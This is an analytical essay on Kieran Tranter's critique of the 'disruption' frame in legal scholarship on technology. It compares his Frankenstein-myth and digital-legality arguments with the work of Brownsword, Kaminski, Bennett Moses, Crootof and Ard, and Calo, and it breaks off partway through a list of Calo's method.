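# Kieran Tranter's critique of "disruptive technology" in legal writing

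## The recurring pattern in legal writing about technology

Law and technology is a branch of legal scholarship about how law should respond to new technologies. Scholars in the field have written about railways, spaceflight, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), cloning, the internet and artificial intelligence, mostly one at a time. Kieran Tranter, an Australian legal scholar, writes about this literature as a whole. He argues that lawyers who believe they are responding to a new technology are often retelling an old story, and that the recent habit of saying technology "disrupts" law makes the story harder to notice.

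Tranter holds the Chair of Law, Technology and Future at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and is the founding general editor of the journal *Law, Technology and Humans*. QUT's staff page *Professor Kieran Tranter* describes research that draws on the humanities, and especially on the cultural stories through which people understand law and technology. His main texts on the subject are:

- *Terror in the Texts* (2002), on space law and American science fiction
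- *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology* (2007), which sets out the "Frankenstein myth"
- *The Law and Technology Enterprise* (2011), on the template of legal scholarship about technology
- *The Speculative Jurisdiction* (2011), on science fiction as a source for that scholarship
- *Disrupting Technology Disrupting Law* (2017), the commentary against the language of disruption, which came out in print in 2021
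- *Living in Technical Legality* (2018), a book on science fiction and law as technology
- a review of Penny Crofts and Honni van Rijswijk's book *Technology* (2021)

### What "disruption" meant, and the older complaint

The word "disruptive" reached lawyers from business schools. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, introduced the theory of disruptive innovation with Joseph Bower in 1995. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) restated it as a process with a definite order. Established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding and profitable customers until the products exceed what other customers need. A smaller firm wins these neglected customers with something cheaper that mainstream buyers consider inferior, or sells to people who had bought nothing before. The established firms are pursuing higher margins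 and don't respond. The newcomer then improves its product and moves upmarket, and disruption has occurred once mainstream customers adopt the product in volume. Netflix is their standard example. In 1997 it sent films by post, which didn't suit people who wanted a new release that evening, so the rental chain Blockbuster could ignore it. Netflix later reached Blockbuster's core customers through streaming.

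This narrow idea excludes much of what people call disruptive. An innovation that gives existing customers a better product is "sustaining", however dramatic it is. Uber is not disruptive in this sense, because it began in San Francisco, which had plenty of taxis, and sold a better ride to people who already hired cars. Its success was an anomaly for the theory, and Christensen and colleagues explained it largely by regulation, which had shaped the market long before the app appeared. Many cities control who may run a taxi and what the fare is, so taxi companies had rarely innovated.

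The same article objects that many people use the word for any upheaval in which successful companies stumble. According to the World Economic Forum's *4 common misconceptions about disruption from Clay Christensen* (2015), "disruption" had appeared more than 2,000 times in articles in the previous year. Peters, de Silva-Wijeyeratne and Flood, introducing a special issue of the *Griffith Law Review*, found the change in the Macquarie, an Australian dictionary. The 2003 edition gave two senses of "disrupt", to interrupt continuity and to cause disorder. By 2018 the editors had added a third, for an innovation that displaces an existing market or technology.

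Some lawyers did learn the narrow meaning. Kaiser, in *Revisiting the Definition of "Disruptive Innovation"*, told readers of a law-journal blog that knowing it would help them judge the risks in a client's business model. This still applies the theory to companies. Saying that a technology disrupts *law* stretches the theory further, since contract law, for example, has no low-end customers for a rival to take.

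Lawyers complained that law must "catch up" with technology long before "disruptive" became a fashionable word. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found the metaphor of a race in writing on railroads, IVF, computers and the internet. She took it as a sign of real legal problems, which she sorted into types. Tranter was more interested in why lawyers find the metaphor so natural. In a blog post, *Stories of Autonomy, Technology and Law* (2009), he traced it to a popular account of human origins in which tools made us human and law was added later, which implies that law will always lag behind technology.

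Tranter's second story comes from the social contract tradition of Hobbes and Locke, in which people escape the state of nature by agreeing to a legal order, and technology is among the benefits of the peace that follows. In this story, law comes first and can control the technology it made possible. Tranter's example is Francis Fukuyama's call for law to save humanity from biotechnology. The two stories contradict each other, but Tranter observed that legal scholars sometimes draw on both at once, which would explain why they write both that law is hopelessly late and that it will rescue us.

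### The Frankenstein myth

The fullest early version of Tranter's argument came out of a 2007 symposium that Bernstein (2007) organised with Frank Pasquale, in a Minnesota law journal and on a companion blog. The contributors asked whether there should be a general theory of law and technology instead of separate literatures on subjects such as genetics and communications. Tranter replied that legal scholars already shared a theory, which they had taken from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* without saying so.

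Tranter reads *Frankenstein* as a set of roles. Victor Frankenstein is the scientist too absorbed in his technique to think about its consequences. His creature stands outside human society and is capable of both good and harm. It saves a child and reads Milton, but it also murders Victor's bride. Everyone else is helpless. The novel has "no Inquisition or Royal Society" to restrain the scientist or his creature, and lawyers who retell the story give that role to law.

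Tranter illustrates the pattern with a 2003 article by the American law professor Glenn Reynolds on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Reynolds begins by noting that society has not yet considered the wider dimensions of the research, which puts the scientists in Victor Frankenstein's position. He then surveys nanotechnology's possible benefits and harms, which gives it the creature's double character. Most of the article covers the next step, in which a society exposed to this power turns to law. The only remaining question is which legal instrument to use. Reynolds weighs the advantages and disadvantages of a ban, then compares nanotechnology with nuclear technology, where governments kept much of the work under military restriction, and with biotechnology, where they regulated it. He rejects prohibition and military control and recommends a mixture of guidelines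 and licensing. In Reynolds's account, all will be well provided "the political system will approach these questions with wisdom, rather than arrogance".

Reynolds's article fits the story of *Frankenstein* well, but perhaps too easily. Reynolds lists benefits and harms and then chooses a regulatory instrument, as any competent policy analyst would. If that is enough to retell *Frankenstein*, almost all policy writing does so. One article also cannot establish a habit of the whole field. The comparison does identify Reynolds's starting point. In Tranter's presentation of the article, nanotechnology comes out of the laboratory into a society that had no part in making it. But law was involved in the laboratory's work from the beginning, through research grants, patents and procurement contracts.

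### The rescuer as a second monster

After finding that law is cast as the rescuer, Tranter asks what kind of thing law is. Reynolds compares legal options by their drawbacks and results, much as an engineer compares components. This method does not tell the lawyer which ends to pursue. Law becomes a power that can do good or harm depending on who directs it, which is how the creature was described. The lawyer has therefore taken Victor's place, and the law that society called on for protection from one monster has become another, which Tranter calls the "tame" monster of law.

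Arthur Cockfield, another scholar in the field, suggested in 2005 that "law is technology", and Tranter takes the idea further. He uses "law as technology" to mean the view that law is a tool for producing chosen outcomes and therefore belongs in the same category as the machines it is supposed to control. He finds this view in authors who otherwise disagree. One wants licensing, another wants economic incentives, and a third would leave matters to the courts, but they are all arguing about which tool works.

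He also gives the view a history. Judges of the old English common law claimed only to declare rules that had existed since time immemorial. With Hobbes's sovereign, law became valid because someone with authority had made it, and the sovereign could remake it for any purpose. Tranter connects this idea to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who later held office under the Nazis, and who complained that the modern state's technical apparatus was indifferent between "a silk blouse and poison gas". He then turns to the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, for whom the concentration camp shows what sovereign power over human bodies finally amounts to. These ideas are far removed from a paper on licensing nanotechnology. In the companion blog posts, which end with *From Theory to Method* (2007), Tranter conceded that this reading gives little guidance for research and mostly repeats what the Frankenstein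 image had already shown.

One of the two objections Tranter anticipated is that the irony may be interesting but makes no difference to policy. His article barely answers this objection, and even lends it some support by citing Kierkegaard, who thought that irony sets limits and so helps people to live practically. In his blog post *Frankenstein and Law as Technology* (2007), he said he would "sidestep" the point, and borrowed Pasquale's defence that theory makes a field's assumptions explicit so that others can criticise them.

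The other objection is that law, if it is a technology, is one that people tamed long ago, as familiar as the car. Tranter replies that motor vehicles were the world's eleventh biggest killer in 2002, and nobody excuses them for being familiar. That is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that any particular law kills or maims anyone. Lyria Bennett Moses, whose own work was among the scholarship under discussion, made roughly this point in a comment under the post. Some technologies are monstrous and some are not, so anyone who criticises a proposal to regulate, say, a technology that threatens privacy has to say what harm that regulation would do, and calling law a technology doesn't identify that harm. Bennett Moses did accept that the metaphor is useful as a warning against building a new monster to control the old one.

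Her objection seems right about policy, but Tranter's later writing suggests that he had a different aim. When Tranter (2018) summarised his book for general readers, he repeated the irony ("the monster has won") but was not gloomy about it. He reasoned that people have lived by means of tools for as long as anyone can trace, so law never had a technology-free human society to protect. If so, the mistake is to set technology against humanity and law.

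### The template and the crisis event

Tranter's 2011 article *The Law and Technology Enterprise: Uncovering the Template to Legal Scholarship on Technology* describes a pattern, or "template", that he finds in this scholarship whatever the technology. He had sketched an early form of it four years earlier in the blog post "Theory or Theorizing", where he called it "legal hysteria". In this pattern, an author warns that technological change has made the law out of date, which endangers the social goods that the law secured.

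Tranter exempted his fellow contributors from the charge of hysteria. Their work used evidence about how technologies spread and how institutions react, and he thought it far more sophisticated. But it also aimed at better regulation, so in his view it still treated law as a technique. An author can therefore follow the template even in calm writing based on data.

The pattern also needs a trigger, which in Tranter's account of cloning is usually a crisis event, meaning a public event that makes a technology seem to require new law. His example in *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* (2018), the opening chapter of his book, is the 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly herself was unremarkable, but news media, legislators, health departments, law reform commissions and law schools took her as a sign of a future that somebody had to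 stop. In the early 2000s the worry widened from the cloning of babies to therapeutic cloning and research on embryonic stem cells, and governments across the West, including Australia's, turned to legislation. Tranter's point is that lawyers had moved from discussing what existed to discussing what might exist.

Tranter is less charitable to the lawyers than he could be. Dolly was evidence as well as a symbol, because a laboratory had cloned a sheep and people feared someone would clone a human. Legislators who waited for a cloned child before acting would have had to justify the delay. Still, little of the debate that followed this crisis event was about the sheep.

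Tranter's own historical work is probably better evidence for his case than the comparison with Shelley, though it covers only one statute. He studied an Australian motor vehicle law of 1909, which cultural historians had treated as a simple reaction to the car. In government files, the automobile club's letters, parliamentary debates and newspapers, he found public anxiety about motoring, but also the personalities of particular politicians, lobbying by motorists, and some thought about how well the English laws were working. The public culture of the time celebrated the car as progress and regarded regulation by statute as the most modern way to govern. Enthusiasm for the car and for the law came from the same source, and in Tranter's account the law did not lag behind the car. A historian who began by assuming a race between them would have missed this.

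### Where the imagined futures come from

Tranter also argues that lawyers who legislate for what might happen get their pictures of it from science fiction. He made an early version of this argument about space law in *Terror in the Texts*, which reads the legal writing alongside American science fiction from the genre's "golden age" and finds in both a promise of abundance through technology and a persistent fear of the opposite. *The Speculative Jurisdiction* extends the claim to scholarship on early space technology, IVF, and virtual worlds (shared online environments). In all three, Tranter argues, science fiction is a "storehouse" from which lawyers take the futures that justify their writing.

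Scholars writing on human cloning, as Tranter pointed out in his last blog post, kept mentioning *Brave New World*, *The Boys from Brazil* and *Jurassic Park*. Tranter holds that these references do more than enliven the first page. In the abstract of *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology*, he claims that the laws people called for after Dolly the sheep was cloned were responses to cloning futures taken directly from science fiction. Counting allusions cannot prove this causal claim, because a legislator might oppose cloning on religious or medical grounds and mention *Brave New World* only because it is well known. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that stories partly substitute for experience when nobody has experience of a technology.

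Tranter proposes that lawyers read science fiction more thoroughly rather than give up its stories, since the genre has a wider range of futures than the handful that legal scholars keep citing. In *The legal imaginary and science fiction*, Green, Travis and Tranter (2024) use the word "imaginary" for what connects stories, myths and memes with rules and institutions. An imaginary in this sense is a shared stock of images that shapes what people expect of a technology and which laws seem possible.

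Tranter draws on both of his 2011 articles in his review of Crofts and van Rijswijk, where he writes that technology law rests on two foundations. The first is that its scholars take popular images of a technology seriously, such as the idea that automation threatens human agency or that biotechnology has a "yuck factor". The second is that they inherit from modern law, the law that states make and courts apply, the idea that legal study means working with the enacted rules of a state or an international body. He cites *The Speculative Jurisdiction* for the first foundation and *The Law and Technology Enterprise* for the second. Together, the two foundations explain why scholars who speculate freely about a technology's future still propose a statute as the response.

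As Tranter reads them, Crofts and van Rijswijk give up both foundations. They study the slave trade, how negligence law developed alongside industrial capitalism, and changes in what counts as theft. They see the big online platforms as corporations, whose conduct critical lawyers had been describing for decades, while other scholars have treated the platforms as new and baffling.

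## Tranter's argument against the language of disruption

Tranter made his case against "disruption" in a commentary called *Disrupting Technology Disrupting Law*. SAGE published it online in April 2017, and it came out in print four years later in *Law, Culture and the Humanities*, volume 17, issue 2, pages 158 to 171.

His target is the "disruption frame", a way of writing in which technology arrives as a wave of sudden change that law must manage. The argument that Tranter summarises in the abstract breaks down into four premises:

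1. Lawyers increasingly use disruption as their framework for writing about technology.
2. The frame is presentist. Writers who adopt it treat the present as exceptional, with little sense of the past and no coherent picture of the future.
3. The frame contradicts itself. It combines extreme change, "a tsunami of disruption needing law", with the assumption that the forms of modern law will endure.
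4. The frame affirms that modern law can manage disruption, and so hides a larger change in law itself as law becomes digital.

Tranter concludes that technology "is disrupting law in much more significant ways" than lawyers who use the disruption frame consider. He agrees with them that law is being disrupted, but he looks for the disruption in how law itself works rather than in the technologies that law regulates.

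### What the commentary adds to the template

The commentary keeps two parts of the template Tranter described in 2011. Technology still comes from outside society, and law still comes to the rescue. Vincent Goding and Tranter later summarised this plot in *'The machine runs itself'* (2021), an article on Australian cloning law: "Technology causes disruption. Law must catch-up." In a 2021 book review, *Penny Crofts and Honni van Rijswijk (2021) Technology*, Tranter praised the two writers for not treating technology as "a thing descending to disrupt society".

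In 2017, Tranter added a criticism of how lawyers treat time, arguing that they misjudge their own place in history. The earlier template critique, which Goding and Tranter restated in *The Robot and Human Futures* (2023), concerned where lawyers get their pictures of the future and what sort of law they call on.

The criticism of law as rescuer also changes. In the Frankenstein version, law is dangerous because its power can serve any purpose, while in the commentary the lawyers' mistake is to assume that law will still exist in its familiar form when they need it. The idea of law as technology connects the two criticisms. If law is a technology made of paper, writing and trained people, a change in information technology can alter law as well as the things law governs. Bennett Moses had objected that calling law a technology doesn't identify any harm. The commentary puts the idea to a more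 specific use, as a reason to expect law to change.

### How common the frame is

The objections to the four premises from here on are analysis, and none of them comes from a published reply to Tranter.

"Increasingly" is a claim about frequency over time. Establishing it would require sampling legal articles on technology from successive years and recording how many use the frame. The World Economic Forum's count does not establish it, because it covered the press in general. Counting the word "disruption" in law journals would not be enough either, since lawyers can describe a wave of change that law must catch without using the word, or use the word in another sense. Tranter's own review, for example, says approvingly that Crofts and van Rijswijk's book "disrupts" technology law.

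"Disruption" also has alternatives. In *The Professions Engagements with LawTech*, which Tranter co-wrote, Webley, Flood and colleagues (2019) found three narratives about technology in legal services: it augments lawyers' work, disrupts it, or ends it. They studied the legal profession, not the law that governs technology, but their finding makes it less likely that disruption is the only frame lawyers use. Even in 2026, Arvidsson and Tranter's *Ordering of Human-Artificial Intelligent Constructs* listed "disruption" alongside "revolution" and "crisis" as common phrases.

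Most of Tranter's argument does not depend on this premise. If only a minority of lawyers wrote this way, they could still be wrong about time and law, though their error would matter less.

### Presentism and the lawyers' future

Tranter calls the presentism of the frame "surprising", and his later work explains why. In *Sisyphus and the Present* (2022), he argues that modern law depends on keeping past, present and future in order. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher John Finnis, in which a valid act of law-making at time T1 changes the law from what it was at T0, and the new law holds until another valid act replaces it. Contract has the same structure, with negotiation in the past, agreement in the present and performance in the future. Tranter also finds this ordering of time in smaller things, such as billable hours and the date in a police officer's notepad. Lawyers trained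 to think this way ought to be good at placing a new technology in a sequence.

The charge that legal writers on disruption neglect the past is well supported. As Tranter recounts, scholars were trying to express legal decisions in symbolic logic in the late 1940s. Lawyers were publishing on computers and legal practice in the 1960s, and a 1986 paper presented the British Nationality Act as a logic program. A lawyer in 2017 who described digital technology as a sudden arrival overlooked almost seventy years of attempts to combine computers with law. Tranter makes the same point about an older machine in his study of the 1909 motor car statute.

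His charge that these writers are presentists is harder to accept, because elsewhere he says that lawyers who write about technology think of little but the future. His example in *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* is *Code*, Lawrence Lessig's influential 1999 book on regulating the internet, which Tranter describes as prophetic in tone and full of what-ifs. He concludes that the "horizon" of the whole field is the future.

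The two claims are compatible if the emphasis falls on the word "coherent". A lawyer can imagine many frightening or attractive futures without working out what a court or a statute would be in any of them. On this reading, a presentist imagines a transformed world that still has today's law. This is probably what Tranter means, but it weakens the argument. The imagined future is incoherent because law alone stays the same in it, and that is also the alleged contradiction. Tranter therefore counts largely the same fault twice, once as presentism about the future and once as a contradiction.

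### Extreme change and enduring forms

Technology can change very fast while the forms of modern law endure, because stable forms can govern changing objects. Tranter himself gave a good example in 2007, when he listed the law involved in driving down a street. The driver is subject to licensing rules, criminal law, tort and insurance, and owning the car involves contract, consumer protection and property law. Cars have changed greatly since 1909, but lawyers still deal with them under these headings.

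Modern law also makes change easy. In the 2022 article, Tranter describes it as "plastic" because a legislature can always replace an old rule with a new one. Finnis's sequence of T0 and T1 describes this process, in which the rules change but the procedure for changing them does not. A lawyer who expects a flood of new technology and proposes a statute is using modern law for its ordinary purpose.

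To show a real conflict, Tranter also needs the premise that the change affects the materials people use to make law. He draws on Cornelia Vismann's *Files*, a history of law's physical equipment, which connects Roman law to the codex, the bound book that replaced the scroll, and modern bureaucratic regulation to the files, safes and staples of the late nineteenth-century office. If law consists of practices of reading, writing and filing, and digital technology is transforming those practices everywhere, then it is inconsistent to expect law's forms to stay the same.

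A sceptic could reply that a statute has the same words on a screen as on paper, and that a judge applies the same rule either way. Tranter's history partly answers this objection. In his 2007 account, the old English common law was oral. Lawyers memorised speeches and decisions, and written records were cryptic memory aids for people who already knew the craft. Anyone who can read may look up modern law. So law has changed its main medium once before, and it became a different kind of law. But Tranter also gives a large part in the story to the growing power of the Crown and Parliament in the same period, so the medium may have mattered a good deal without being the cause.

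Even without the further premise, the frame implies that technology changes everything except the tool lawyers plan to use on it. Calling this a contradiction would be too strong, but nobody has explained the exemption, and it needs a defence.

### Digital legality and the end of the paper archive

Tranter calls the larger change "digital legality", meaning ordering by digital systems instead of by paper records and human decisions. He describes it in "I, Archive", a chapter that uses the short-lived Syfy television series *Caprica* to follow the end of modern law's paper archive and imagine what comes after it.

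The archive matters to Tranter because modern law uses it to connect the past to the future. Officials write, date and file records, and later officials read them to decide what will happen to someone. When he returned to the chapter's idea in 2022, he called the combination of paper and trained lawyers a "time-death machine". The phrase draws partly on the American legal scholar Robert Cover, who argued that when a judge interprets a text, people may lose their property, their liberty or their lives. Tranter's machine determines in the present who will have assets, who will go to prison and, where there is a death penalty, when someone will die.

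Its digital successor, in the *Caprica* chapter, has three features: inhuman speed; autonomy, since automated systems can reach results without a person deciding each case; and hybridity, the mixing of people with digital systems. On hybridity, Goding and Tranter argue that lawyers who write about robots picture a separate machine with its own body, as in the robot stories of Karel Čapek and Isaac Asimov. Actual automated systems are often only loosely tied to any one body, and they merge with the people who use them. Lawyers who insist on separating humans from robots will overlook what Goding and Tranter call "new and different makers and subjects of law".

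The 2022 article develops the contrast with modern law further, and drops autonomy and hybridity from the list of main features in favour of code, rigidity and a changed relation to time:

| | Modern law | Digital legality |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The pace at which people read, write and move paper | Seemingly instantaneous |
| Medium | Writing, which people interpret | Code and data |
| Change | New law replaces old law | New code goes on top of old code |
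| Time | Past, present and future in sequence | A continuous present |

In the *Caprica* chapter, Tranter proposes that legal theorists should learn how digital legality works and how people program it. They should concentrate on establishing "pause moments" in the code, where an automated process would stop and "the human and the analogue" could take part.

This is more constructive than most of what Tranter had offered in 2007, but it needs more detail. A pause achieves little if the person only clicks to continue, and Tranter's own description of digital life in 2022 is full of menial, repetitive clicking that "a bot" could do. The person at the pause would need time, information and the authority to change the result. If new code only goes on top of old code, designers would also have to include the pauses early. Somebody would have to make them do so, most obviously a legislature. That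 would bring back modern law as the rescuer, this time to protect people from digital law.

### Tranter's own claim of disruption

Tranter ends his argument by openly claiming that technology is disrupting law. In 2022 he wrote again that the digital is disrupting legal practice, legality and "what it means to be human". A critic could fairly ask whether he too treats the present as exceptional.

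Tranter has a good defence against the objection that he ignores history before the internet. He compares digital legality with oral and paper law, and he knows how long people have been trying to automate legal decisions. In 2018 he also held that people have lived with technology for a very long time.

Tranter's picture of the future is more definite than the one he criticises, but not clearly more reliable. He takes much of it from a television series, the same kind of source he finds other lawyers using. He does this openly, as he has always recommended, but that doesn't make the picture accurate. Parts of it also look exaggerated. He writes that space and time "evaporate as barriers" online and that national jurisdictions are marginal there, yet in the same passage he has to treat European and Chinese data laws as exceptions. His contrast between plastic law and rigid code is a matter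 of degree, since legislatures also pile amendments on top of old statutes.

A more serious difficulty is that Tranter uses "presentism" differently in the two articles. In 2017 he used it for a fault in how lawyers write, but in 2022 he calls it the "most singular and essential feature" of digital legality, in which past and future blur into a single present. If he is right, lawyers may be losing their sense of time because of the legal order they work in, and reading more history would not restore it. Yet Tranter's own argument depends on ordinary chronology, because his evidence that law is changing is a comparison between what it was and what it is becoming.

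The frame also may not hide this change. In their 2021 article on cloning law, Goding and Tranter noted that some scholars already worry that "technological management" is eclipsing law as a way of organising human life. If any of those scholars also write about disruption, the frame has not stopped them from seeing a change in law at least as large as the one Tranter describes.

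## Do legal theories of disruption fit the criticism?

Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London, writes about both disruption and technological management. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), he argues that technology has disrupted law in two waves, and that in the second, technical controls are taking over work that legal rules used to do. If Tranter's criticism holds for legal writing on disruption in general, it should hold for this paper.

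### When machines replace rules

The first wave makes people doubt the content of existing rules, and Brownsword traces it back to early industrialisation. Criminal law had traditionally required a guilty mind, but from the mid-nineteenth century English and American courts accepted that people could be guilty of selling adulterated food or polluting a waterway without proof of intent or negligence. In contract law, an 1877 case about a railway's terms and conditions changed the test from whether the customer knew of the terms and had agreed to them to whether the company had given reasonable notice of them. IVF exposed a gap because no British law explicitly authorised it, and Parliament eventually passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

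In the second wave, people question whether to rely on rules at all. Shortly before Christmas 2018, a reported drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days. Some people wanted tougher rules, and the government extended the no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Others wanted technology that would prevent drones from flying near an airport or bring them down. A no-fly zone only sets out what people ought to do, so they can still break the rule, while the strictest technical controls would make breaking it impossible.

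Most of Tranter's charges fail against Brownsword. He likes the metaphor of the wave, but his first wave has lasted well over a century, so the charge of presentism doesn't fit. He doesn't assume that the forms of modern law will endure, and his main subject is the transformation that the disruption frame supposedly hides. He used the phrase "technological management" in the title of a 2011 article, six years before Tranter's commentary.

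Brownsword (2022) later went further in *Law, authority, and respect*, describing three waves that differ from the earlier two. First, cyberspace weakens national legal systems' claim to authority. Then technologies that promise to govern better than humans with rules upset the debate about why anyone should respect the law. Finally, the concepts of authority and respect themselves come into doubt, since questions about them may lose their relevance once machines govern.

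One of Tranter's criticisms, that legal writing treats law as a technology, does apply to Brownsword. In 2019 he recommended that lawyers think of "a set of tools that can be employed for regulatory purposes", with legal rules as one kind among several. But he also says that regulators must use these tools first to protect the essential conditions for human social existence, which he calls the commons, and he wants a new understanding of the rule of law to go with this. His account of the two waves parallels Tranter's critique but doesn't mention Tranter, so it isn't a reply to him.

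Disruption can also be a matter of degree. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), Liu, Maas and colleagues proposed a model that starts from what a technology newly allows people to do. These new possibilities can produce a disruptive moment for regulators, after which law may adapt (development), give way to something else (displacement) or break down (destruction). In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard point out that Liu and colleagues set a high threshold, under which a development is legally disruptive only if it can, for example, displace "core legal presumptions" or systematically distort how a legal system works.

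Liu and colleagues want a general model because they think lawyers respond to AI one alarming case at a time. Their best example is deepfakes, the realistic fake videos that began to appear in 2017. Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography in 2019, and California and China followed with bans of their own. Liu and colleagues object that this focus on video neglects cruder fakes that need no AI and fake text, which may be more useful in political information warfare. The focus on video also treats symptoms and leads legislators to concentrate on whatever gets publicity.

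This resembles Tranter's complaint about crisis events, though Liu and colleagues make their case without mentioning him. His charge that writing on disruption assumes legal forms will endure doesn't apply to a model that includes destruction as a possible outcome. His complaint about management is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues say a model helps people "chart, manage and mitigate" the disruptive effects of AI. That makes sense while law is developing, but if the legal system itself has broken down, it's unclear who would manage those effects, or with what.

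### The scene a law assumes

Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, keeps "disruption" in quotation marks and gives it a narrower meaning. She borrows from the American scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel the idea that every legal principle comes with an "imagined regulatory scene", a picture of the typical situation it is meant for. For example, the American principle that government should not discriminate against speech because of its content comes with a picture of officials censoring Communist literature or antiwar protesters.

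The scene matters because law is rarely the only restraint on what people do. A person who doesn't want to be photographed may hear the shutter, shame the photographer into stopping or put up a fence. Law has to deal only with what these don't prevent. A drone takes pictures from above the fence, and its operator may be too far away to shame. Drones are also cheap enough for many people to own. The law hasn't changed, but it now protects people less. Kaminski finds the same reasoning in Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article on the right to privacy, which argued for new law after easy-to-use cameras and gossip newspapers had arrived together.

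Kaminski's argument about drones depends on an argument from 1890, so she can hardly be a presentist. She also holds that law takes part in its own disruption, rather than treating technology as an outside force, and she warns in a footnote that "disruption" implies "a one-way arrow of influence". In her view, a feature of a technology causes legal trouble only because lawyers have built doctrines that make the feature relevant. She also accepts that technology can enforce rules automatically, without a court.

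Tranter's point about enduring forms has some force, since in Kaminski's main examples lawmakers repair the balance with more law. But Kaminski says the argument can also support deregulation or a change in the technology's design. She raises a different objection, that this way of reasoning may be inherently conservative. People who reason this way can assume that the balance was once perfect, and they may leave social norms no time to adjust, the way norms adjusted to cameras.

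Kaminski's scenes also differ from the imaginaries in Tranter's work. She distinguishes them from the shared visions that scholars call "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are often about the future, whereas judges and regulators regularly build their scenes from current or past practice. The mistake Tranter describes is borrowing a future from science fiction, while the one Kaminski describes is relying on an outdated picture of ordinary life. A lawyer could easily make both. Kaminski develops her idea from Balkin, Siegel and the internet-law scholar Joel Reidenberg, without citing Tranter.

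### A speed limit and a car with no driver

Some scholars find the legal problems that follow a new technology without needing a theory of disruption. Bennett Moses sorts them into four classes. Suppose a rule says that a driver must not exceed 100 kilometres an hour, and a car arrives that drives itself. Her classes would apply as follows:

1. *A need for special laws.* Legislators may want to ban driverless cars, license them or subsidise them.
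2. *Uncertainty.* The "driver" could be the passenger, the owner, the manufacturer or nobody.
3. *Rules that cover too much or too little.* If the limit exists because humans react slowly, it may hold back a car that reacts faster. If only a human can be a driver, the car may speed without anyone breaking the rule.
4. *Obsolescence.* If slow human reactions were the only reason for the limit, and humans stop driving altogether, the rule has lost its justification.

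A law that solves one of these problems can create another. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described Nevada's early driverless-car law to Hendrix (2025) in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. Legislators wrote the law with Google's car in mind, and it applied whenever a computer did what a driver would do. Luxury carmakers then noticed that this included adaptive cruise control and self-parking. Nevada had to repeal the law within a year and start again.

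Crootof and Ard use the same example of speed limits and autonomous vehicles to explain three kinds of uncertainty. The first concerns application, or whether a limit written for human drivers covers the vehicle. The second is normative and depends on the limit's purpose. A limit meant to allow for human reaction times may be unnecessary, but one meant to cut pollution or save fuel is still relevant. The third is institutional and concerns which body should respond. A court can extend the rule to the vehicle but has no general power to make law. A legislature has that power but lacks an agency's expertise, and an agency that understands road safety may know little about robots.

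The two schemes overlap a good deal. Bennett Moses also discusses courts and agencies, but Crootof and Ard treat the choice between them as a separate kind of problem. They see no need to call any technology exceptional or disruptive. In their view, most existing law applies to most new technologies most of the time, and the idea that law cannot keep up is "facile but persistent".

The remaining problems are real, as the Tennessee case *Davis v. Davis* shows. A divorcing couple disagreed over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the woman. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's Supreme Court then decided that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the parties' interests instead. The law was unclear, whether or not one accepts the image of technological change as a tsunami. Bennett Moses adds that better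 drafting could not have removed every uncertainty of this kind, because legislators cannot define their terms to account for inventions they haven't foreseen.

Bennett Moses doesn't automatically call for a statute either. Her 2005 article *Understanding Legal Responses to Technological Change of In Vitro Fertilization* compares Britain, the United States and parts of Australia, and concludes that legislation is sometimes worse than the alternatives and that it can be wise to wait and see how the alternatives perform. This is a good practical reply to the template, though it predates Tranter's commentary.

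### Whether these methods still treat law as a tool

Tranter could reply, as he did at the 2007 symposium, that even careful work of this kind treats law as a tool. Bennett Moses recognised this difficulty, conceding that on some definitions her article "is itself a technology", but she deferred the question of whether it was an overly technical response.

She also excluded legal regulation from her definition of technology, since new regulatory techniques are themselves legal change and studying their effect on law would be circular. Crootof and Ard also exclude legal systems. These definitions are sensible for their purposes, but they rule out Tranter's main question, which is what happens when the technology that changes is law.

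Speed limits show what these theories might leave out. Kaminski quotes an example from her colleague Harry Surden, in which a car's own computer caps its speed at, say, 100 miles an hour. Nobody can break this limit, so there is no offence for a police officer to notice and no ticket to contest. Bennett Moses might say that the old rule is obsolete, while Crootof and Ard would ask who has the authority to set the cap. Neither scheme has a category for the change in the law's form, from a rule that drivers could disobey and dispute to a feature of the car, though Brownsword's second wave does cover it.

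Tranter's answer has limits, though. When a driverless car injures a pedestrian, somebody must decide who pays, and the decision isn't wrong merely because the judge used law as a tool to reach it. These methods also consider purposes, which Tranter complained that instrumental legal writing ignores. Crootof and Ard ask what the speed limit is for. They also ask lawyers to notice who gains when a government leaves a technology unregulated, since the people it harms must then campaign for rules and may be less organised than the people who profit from it. Lawyers who use the method must state their purposes, although it doesn't determine what those purposes should be.

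Bennett Moses is the only one of these scholars who clearly had an exchange with Tranter. She commented on his blog and thanked him in a 2007 essay on why law and technology needs a theory, and he thanked her in his article on the Frankenstein myth. Crootof and Ard list many scholars who study law and technology in general, including several from the 2007 symposium, but not Tranter.

### Calo's "technological fog"

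The most recent attempt at a method is Calo's short book *Law and technology* (2025), which offers lawyers a step-by-step way to analyse a technology and challenge it to meet society's demands. Oxford University Press published it in 2025, late in the year according to UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), although the bookseller Schweitzer dates the hardback to 17 February 2026.

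Calo uses "technological fog" for misconceptions that keep lawyers from seeing technology clearly. According to Wu (2026), in *Book review*, there are three: technology looks inevitable when it depends on social circumstances, the people who made it are hidden, and it seems impossible to govern. To correct the first, Calo has students read about the Amish, who consider whether a new device suits their community before they accept it.

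His method has four steps:

1. Define the technology, and separate its essential features from those that could have been different.
2. Envision how it will change what people can do, and who will feel the effects.
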